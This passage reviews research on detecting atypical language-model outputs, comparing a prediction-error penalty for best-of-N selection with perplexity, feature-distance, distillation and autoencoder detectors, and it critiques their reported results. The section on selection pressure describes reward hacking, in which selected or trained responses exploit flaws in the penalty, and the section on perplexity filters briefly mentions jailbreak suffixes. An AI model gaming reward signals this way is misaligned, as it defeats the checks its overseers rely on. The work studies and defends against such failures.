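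Whether the point about epistemic uncertainty applies depends on the typical data. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a classifier on three classes of image and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. As they added training data, the uncertainty shrank and out-of-distribution detection got worse. For a linear predictor, more data removes the error everywhere only if the data vary in every direction. Caution's typical data probably come close to varying in every direction, because they are samples from the same model that generates the candidates.

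Whether a response is typical depends on the measure, and the data alone don't determine which measure to use. Li and colleagues consider a vector of many independent random numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. With 10,000 entries, the vector's length is about 100. A vector of zeros has length 0, so it is extremely atypical by that measure, but its average is 0, which is typical.

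When prediction error is the detector, the choice of target determines what counts as atypical. Unusual layouts count if the target responds strongly to layout, and unusual calculations might count if it responds to the steps of a calculation. Replacing random targets with reward-model features changed caution's results because it changed what the error measured.

Li and colleagues also ask whether detection is always the right goal. Many shifts leave the correct answer unchanged, and a good model should handle them without flagging them. The computer program that solves the loan problem is an example. A reward model that scores it correctly would be more useful than a detector that flags it.

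This argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that prediction error can detect every kind of OOD input. It doesn't rule out using prediction error for the narrower task of identifying responses that a particular reward model overrates. Whether it can do this has to be tested empirically, and measuring accuracy alone isn't enough.

### Selection also searches for flaws in the penalty

Best-of-N with caution selects responses with a high reward score and a low prediction error. For some of these responses both values will be accurate, but for others the prediction error will be lower than it should be.

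Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary best-of-N leads to reward hacking when N is large. Subtracting a penalty from the reward prevents this only if the penalty covers the reward model's errors on the responses that could be selected.

Suppose again that one response in 1,000 is badly overrated and the penalty catches 99% of these. One response in 100,000 then escapes the penalty and beats every other candidate, so N can be 100 times as large before the same problem returns. If the overrated responses all fall in the detector's blind spot, the penalty may catch none of them and provide no benefit.

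A high AUROC on ordinary samples doesn't guarantee good selection, because AUROC averages over all pairs of typical and atypical responses, while best-of-N returns a single response from the extreme end of the combined score. An evaluation should also measure how well the detector works on the responses that selection returns as N grows.

The available evidence shows little damage at moderate selection pressure. When Yu and colleagues selected by penalty alone, they chose the response with the lowest prediction error from as many as 512, the largest number they tested. At 512, GSM8K accuracy was only one point below its peak. This is encouraging, but the share of correct answers doesn't show whether the detector itself had become less accurate.

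Training a language model against the penalty would apply much more optimization pressure than best-of-N, which can choose only among responses the model already writes. Training can turn rare responses with misleadingly low error into common ones. Experiments that reward models for internal signals, such as agreement between their own answers, have often found early gains, but in some cases the models later hacked the reward or their responses became much less varied. These signals differ from prediction error, but they also reward a model for being typical.

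A direct test of whether caution is needed would take few resources. Researchers could train two predictors from different random starts on the same typical data, use the first to select responses, and measure both predictors' errors on those responses. If selection exploits accidental flaws in the first predictor, its error will fall further below the second's as N grows. This comparison would miss flaws that both predictors share, so people would also need to examine some of the selected responses.

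Training the detector on known failures could help, but the benefit may not generalise to new ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It then put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A detector trained on overlong answers might likewise catch more overlong answers and still miss the next flaw that selection turns up.

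## Other ways to detect atypical text from a model of typical text

Caution requires training a separate predictor, so it is worth using only if it beats simpler ways to detect atypical text. Yu and colleagues compare it with only one other detector in their main experiments, RND with a random target. Several other detectors need less compute or have been tested more thoroughly on text.

### Perplexity

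A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how badly it predicted the tokens in a text. For a response y of L tokens to a prompt x, the log-perplexity is

−(1/L) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})],

and the perplexity is e raised to that power. If four tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

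Perplexity is the obvious alternative to caution's penalty. Caution treats the language model's own responses as typical, and the language model's probabilities give the exact chance that it would write any particular response. The language model computes these probabilities as it writes, so best-of-N could use them with almost no extra computation.

However, the most probable text isn't always typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 flips, the all-heads sequence is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. It would still be strange to see all heads, because there are about 17 trillion sequences with ten tails and only one with none. The perplexity is 1.11 for all heads and 1.38 for a sequence with ten tails, so an alarm for high perplexity would miss the all-heads sequence. Similarly, a response that keeps repeating one phrase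 can have low perplexity. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) mentions typicality tests as one remedy, which flag both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods.

Familiar text can also have high perplexity. If a sentence has 50 equally good next words, even a perfect model has a perplexity of 50 at that point. As with the noisy TV, a fixed target keeps this aleatoric uncertainty out of the prediction error.

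Averaging over tokens can also hide a single very unlikely choice. Suppose a 200-token response has an average log-perplexity of 0.5, and a second response is the same except that it stops before the required last line. If the model gave stopping there a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only from 1.65 to 1.70.

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) took one model that summarises BBC news articles and another that translates English into French, and tested whether perplexity could identify their outputs for text from other sources. The average AUROC was 0.72 for translations and 0.64 for summaries. They attribute the gap to the number of valid wordings, since an article has many valid summaries but a source sentence leaves a translator few choices.

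For articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. In 2022, Ren and colleagues described a failure that may contribute to this. A model trained on BBC articles often summarises a CNN article with only "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that could easily have low perplexity.

### Likelihood ratios and perplexity filters

A likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that a passage gets from two language models, one trained on typical text and the other on a broader mix. When a passage could have been worded in many valid ways, both models give it a lower probability, so this effect largely cancels in the ratio.

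For example, suppose a familiar summary has a perplexity of 20 under the model of typical text and 30 under the broader model, while a stock sentence has perplexities of 3 and 2. Perplexity under the typical model alone makes the stock sentence look more typical. Dividing the broader model's perplexity by the typical model's gives 1.5 for the summary and 0.67 for the stock sentence, which correctly ranks the summary as more typical.

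Ganguly and colleagues object that likelihood ratios between a base model and its fine-tuned version take too much computation and assume that the base model covers every anomaly. If both models assign a strange text the same low probability, the ratio is 1 and doesn't flag the text. The extra computation matters less for best-of-N, because scoring a finished response usually takes much less time than generating it. The larger difficulty is finding a second model that gives atypical responses higher probability than the first model does.

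A perplexity filter can also screen prompts before a language model answers them. Some attacks add a string of nearly random characters to a harmful request, which should give the prompt a very high perplexity, but an attack in fluent prose might have an ordinary one. Ganguly and colleagues cite a 2023 study of such filters by Jain and colleagues but don't list one among the methods they test, so their results don't show how well one works against the attacks in their benchmarks.

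### Distance between features

Instead of using probabilities, a detector can measure how far a text's features lie from those of typical texts. Ren and colleagues averaged the features of all the tokens in a text to get one vector z, then computed its Mahalanobis distance from the typical texts:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the average of the typical vectors and Σ is their covariance, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose two features vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A text that is 10 above average on the first has d² = 1, but one that is only 5 above average on the second has d² = 25. Caution's penalty doesn't rescale features in this way.

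In Yu and colleagues' linear model, caution's prediction error also estimates a squared distance from typical responses. A program could calculate that distance from the same reward-model features without training a predictor. A real predictor may detect something more complicated, but showing this would require comparing it with the calculated distance.

Like average perplexity, averaged features can hide an anomaly. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens, whose features are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in a typical text and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in an atypical one. Both averages are (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance can't tell the texts apart.

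The AP-OOD method replaces the plain average with attention pooling. It learns a direction w and gives more weight to tokens whose features point that way. With w = (1, 1), the dot products with w are 2 and −2 for the typical tokens and 0 and 0 for the atypical ones. Each token is weighted in proportion to e raised to its dot product, and the weighted average of the dot products is 1.93 for the typical text and 0 for the atypical text. The typical text matches the value pooled over the whole typical dataset, while the atypical text differs from it by 1.93. AP-OOD learns many such directions and adds up the squared differences.

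For their main tests, Hofmann and colleagues trained AP-OOD on features from 100,000 typical texts and no atypical ones. The table gives the average AUROC across four unfamiliar sources of text for summarisation and eight for translation. "Input" means features of the text the model reads, and "output" means features or probabilities of the text it writes.

| Detector | Summaries, input | Summaries, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
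|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 0.638 | – | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | – | 0.793 | – | 0.691 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.916 | 0.883 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.748 | 0.774 |

Deep SVDD is the method in this comparison most similar to prediction error. It trains a network to map every typical input to one fixed point, then scores a new input by how far its output is from that point. It beat the Mahalanobis distance on summaries but not on translation. This is some evidence that a learned error can work on language-model features, though a fixed point is a much simpler target than the target caution uses.

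AP-OOD's results on summarization are strong. When Hofmann and colleagues set the detection threshold to accept 95% of familiar articles, AP-OOD missed 4.7% of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 27.8% for Deep SVDD. Translation was much harder, and AP-OOD missed 70% of unfamiliar cases using output features. Their claim that perplexity beat every other detector based on output features on translation, except AP-OOD, holds for missed cases but not for AUROC, where nearest neighbours scored higher than perplexity.

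All these tests use text from different sources. Best-of-N chooses among responses from one language model to one prompt, and those responses may differ much less. Hofmann and colleagues question how well success on a few datasets predicts the detection of other kinds of atypical text.

### Typicality as a safety filter

*Trust the Typical* applies feature distance to harmful prompts. Its method, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and treats unusual ones as potentially harmful:

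1. Three sentence encoders each turn a prompt into a vector of features.
2. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every safe example, just large enough to contain its k nearest safe neighbours. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many contain it.
3. It draws a similar ball around the new prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. It records whether any safe examples fall inside and what share of them do.
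4. A statistical model of the resulting twelve numbers, fitted only to safe prompts, gives the final score.

Because of step 3, a prompt's score can depend on the other prompts in the same batch. If a test batch contains many similar harmful prompts, each one's ball is small and contains few safe examples, so they are easier to detect. A single harmful prompt among varied ordinary ones might be harder to detect.

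Ganguly and colleagues report that the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine has an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 on six collections of toxic or hateful text. When set to catch 95% of the hateful posts in the Davidson collection, this version wrongly flags 3.5% of safe prompts. They give 61.7% for the best competing method, but their own results include 10.7% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. Perspective had a slightly higher AUROC than T3 on Civil Comments, 0.971 compared with 0.968.

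The safe examples in these tests come from collections of instructions, while the harmful ones come from separate datasets that include many social-media posts. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the style of social-media posts, whether or not it responds to harm. The hash marks in caution's examples create the same kind of ambiguity.

T3 did much worse when harmful requests looked more like ordinary ones. Both versions of the method had AUROCs above 0.95 on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, but only 0.58 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and XSTest. DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognise known harms, reached 0.85 and 0.84 on those two datasets.

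T3 is practical to run during generation. Ganguly and colleagues built it into software that serves language models and had it check responses every 20 tokens, which added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and about 6% for 5,000. This test measured running time, not whether T3 could improve best-of-N, and the main detection results are for prompts rather than responses.

### Students that imitate a language model

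Like RND, other detectors train one network, the student, to imitate another. The warning signal may be the student's error, disagreement between several students, or the uncertainty that a student predicts.

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, train several small language models, called drafts, to imitate a larger one. Each draft predicts probabilities for the next token. If qₖ is the prediction of draft k, q is the drafts' average and p is the prediction they should match, then

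average KL(qₖ‖p) = average KL(qₖ‖q) + KL(q‖p).

The left side is the drafts' average imitation error, measured by the KL divergence instead of squared distance. The right side splits this error into the disagreement among the drafts and the error of their average. For example, suppose two drafts give the first of two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the correct probability is 0.9. The disagreement is then 0.10 and the error of the average is 0.15, for a total of 0.26 after rounding. If the correct probability were 0.7, the error of the average would be zero, but the disagreement would still be 0.10.

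The prediction p should average over many plausible versions of the large model. Running all of them would take too much computation, so Park and colleagues train another model to imitate randomly altered copies of the large one. Their main test used an 8-billion-parameter model and six 3-billion-parameter draft models. Training the drafts on different parts of the data reduced the error in estimated uncertainty from 0.327 to 0.204. The reference values came from three altered copies of the large model, so the result shows that the drafts can estimate the effects of those alterations, but not how well they detect gaps in the large model's training data.

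When Park and colleagues used the signal to find wrong answers on GSM8K, training the drafts didn't improve the ranking of wrong answers above right ones. The AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts and 0.785 with untrained ones. An existing method that repeatedly alters the large model scored 0.782. A separate classifier, fitted to labelled answers, then converted the signal into a probability of error, and these probabilities were more accurate with trained drafts.

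Park and colleagues describe the extra compute as negligible, but their figures conflict. They report that their method uses 75% of the existing method's compute in one comparison and 108% in another. A count of the model passes supports the higher figure. Six 3-billion-parameter drafts and one 8-billion-parameter model total 26 billion parameters, compared with 24 billion for three passes of the large model. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the figure falls to 58%, and the AUROC is still 0.778. The extra compute is small only if a system already runs all the drafts for another purpose, such as faster text generation.

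In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a student model to predict what a language model's answer will mean. For each of 4,000 training questions, they sample 32 answers from the language model and convert each into a vector that represents its meaning. The student takes the language model's hidden state at the end of the question as input and predicts a probability distribution over these vectors.

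The distribution provides two signals. Its spread is available before the language model answers, and a wide spread means that the student expects answers with different meanings. After the model answers, the likelihood measures how well that answer fits the prediction. If the student predicted a single normal distribution with mean μ and a fixed standard deviation σ in every direction, the negative log-likelihood of an answer z would be

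‖z − μ‖²/(2σ²) + a constant.

It would then rank answers exactly as squared prediction error does. The real student predicts a mixture of normal distributions with varying widths, but the likelihood is still its closest counterpart to prediction error.

The table compares these signals on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and on open-ended questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Each AUROC is an average over seven language models. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread among the groups.

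| Signal | Task | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's predicted spread | Right or wrong answer | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Student's likelihood | Right or wrong answer | 0.582 | 0.542 |
| Student's likelihood | Answer to this question or to another | 0.966 | 0.962 |
| Spread of 32 sampled answers | Right or wrong answer | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic entropy | Right or wrong answer | 0.804 | 0.663 |

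The likelihood easily detects an answer to the wrong question but is only slightly better than guessing at detecting a false one. For a question about the capital of Australia, the false answer "Sydney" is close in meaning to "Canberra", whereas "photosynthesis" is far from both. Phillips and colleagues recommend the likelihood for detecting mismatched answers, but not as a test of truth by itself. Its performance also depends on the training questions. On the dataset that a student hadn't trained on, the AUROC for mismatched answers fell to between 0.75 and 0.84.

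In another of their tests, which is closer to best-of-N, the student picked whichever of four answers to an MMLU question had the highest likelihood. It was right 29% to 36% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that a model of typical answers has trouble choosing between plausible ones. Caution could do better because it uses a reward model's features and takes the whole response as input, but its published results don't separate that ability from a preference for the required format.

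A student can also learn to output how much evidence supports its prediction. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) train a text classifier that outputs one positive number for each class. The outputs (2, 2, 2) and (200, 200, 200) both give equal probabilities, but the larger numbers indicate more confidence in those probabilities. The student ran 11 to 36 times as fast as the teacher, which processes each text with several prompts. The student needs a fixed list of classes, so it can't score free-form responses without changes.

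### Errors in reconstructing a language model's features

An autoencoder, like the CVAE used to compute a penalty in offline reinforcement learning, is trained to reproduce its input, and a high reconstruction error can be a sign that the input is atypical. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measure this error on the internal features of language models.

Their sparse autoencoder represents each token's features as a combination of a few learned patterns. The warning score is the sum of the reconstruction error, divided by its median on the training data, and a second term that is larger when rare patterns are active. A pattern with strength 1 adds log(99), or about 4.6, to this term if it was active on 1% of training examples, and nothing if it was active on half of them. An atypical text can therefore get a high score even if the autoencoder reconstructs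 it well.

Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model on simple stories without spelling mistakes. When they then put a typo in every word, almost 30% more patterns became active in one of the model's layers. They also added typos to 5% of the words in MMLU questions, which lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 66.7% to 51.0% and increased the number of active patterns. These results link unfamiliar internal features to worse performance, but pattern counts don't show how much reconstruction error contributes by itself.

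*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, warns that a powerful autoencoder can also reconstruct atypical inputs well. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their most accurate predictors were worse detectors. However, caution's predictor has to produce the reward model's features from the text, whereas an autoencoder is given the features it must reproduce.

No published study appears to report the AUROC of RND as a detector on a language model's internal features. Yu and colleagues came closest with their random-target test, but they reported only the accuracy of the selected answers.

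### The detectors compared

Of these detectors, only RND with a random target appears to have been compared directly with caution. Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance would be the easiest to add to the comparison, because both could use the same stored responses. The weight of each penalty should be tuned separately, on problems not used in the comparison, so that differences in scale don't decide the result.

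The AUROCs in the table come from different tasks, so they don't rank the detectors.

| Detector | Signal | Training data | Extra cost per response | Best evidence | Compared with caution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Average surprise at each token | None beyond the language model's own | Almost none if the same model wrote the text | AUROC 0.72 for unfamiliar translations | No |
| Likelihood ratio | Difference in surprise between two language models | Typical text and a broader mix | One pass through a second language model | No figures in the main comparisons above | No |
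| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average typical features | Features of typical text | A small calculation if the features are available | AUROC 0.88 for unfamiliar articles | No |
| AP-OOD | Distance after attention pooling | Features of typical text | Less than a pass through the text encoder | AUROC 0.99 for unfamiliar articles | No |
| T3 | Position relative to safe examples | Safe prompts | Three text encoders and a neighbour search | AUROC 0.96–0.99 for toxic text | No |
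| Draft models | Imitation error, including disagreement | Responses from the large model | Several small-model passes and one large-model pass | AUROC 0.78 for wrong GSM8K answers | No |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | Predicted spread, or likelihood of an answer | 32 sampled answers per question | A small student, plus an answer encoder for the likelihood | AUROC 0.97 for mismatched answers, 0.71 for wrong ones | No |
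| Sparse autoencoder | Reconstruction error and rare patterns | Language-model features | One autoencoder pass per token | Almost 30% more active patterns with typos | No |
| RND with a random target | Error in predicting random outputs | The language model's responses | Target and predictor passes | Up to 3.7 points higher final accuracy on GSM8K | Yes, and caution did better |
| Caution | Error in predicting reward-model features | The language model's responses | One predictor pass | 9.6 points higher final accuracy on GSM8K | – |
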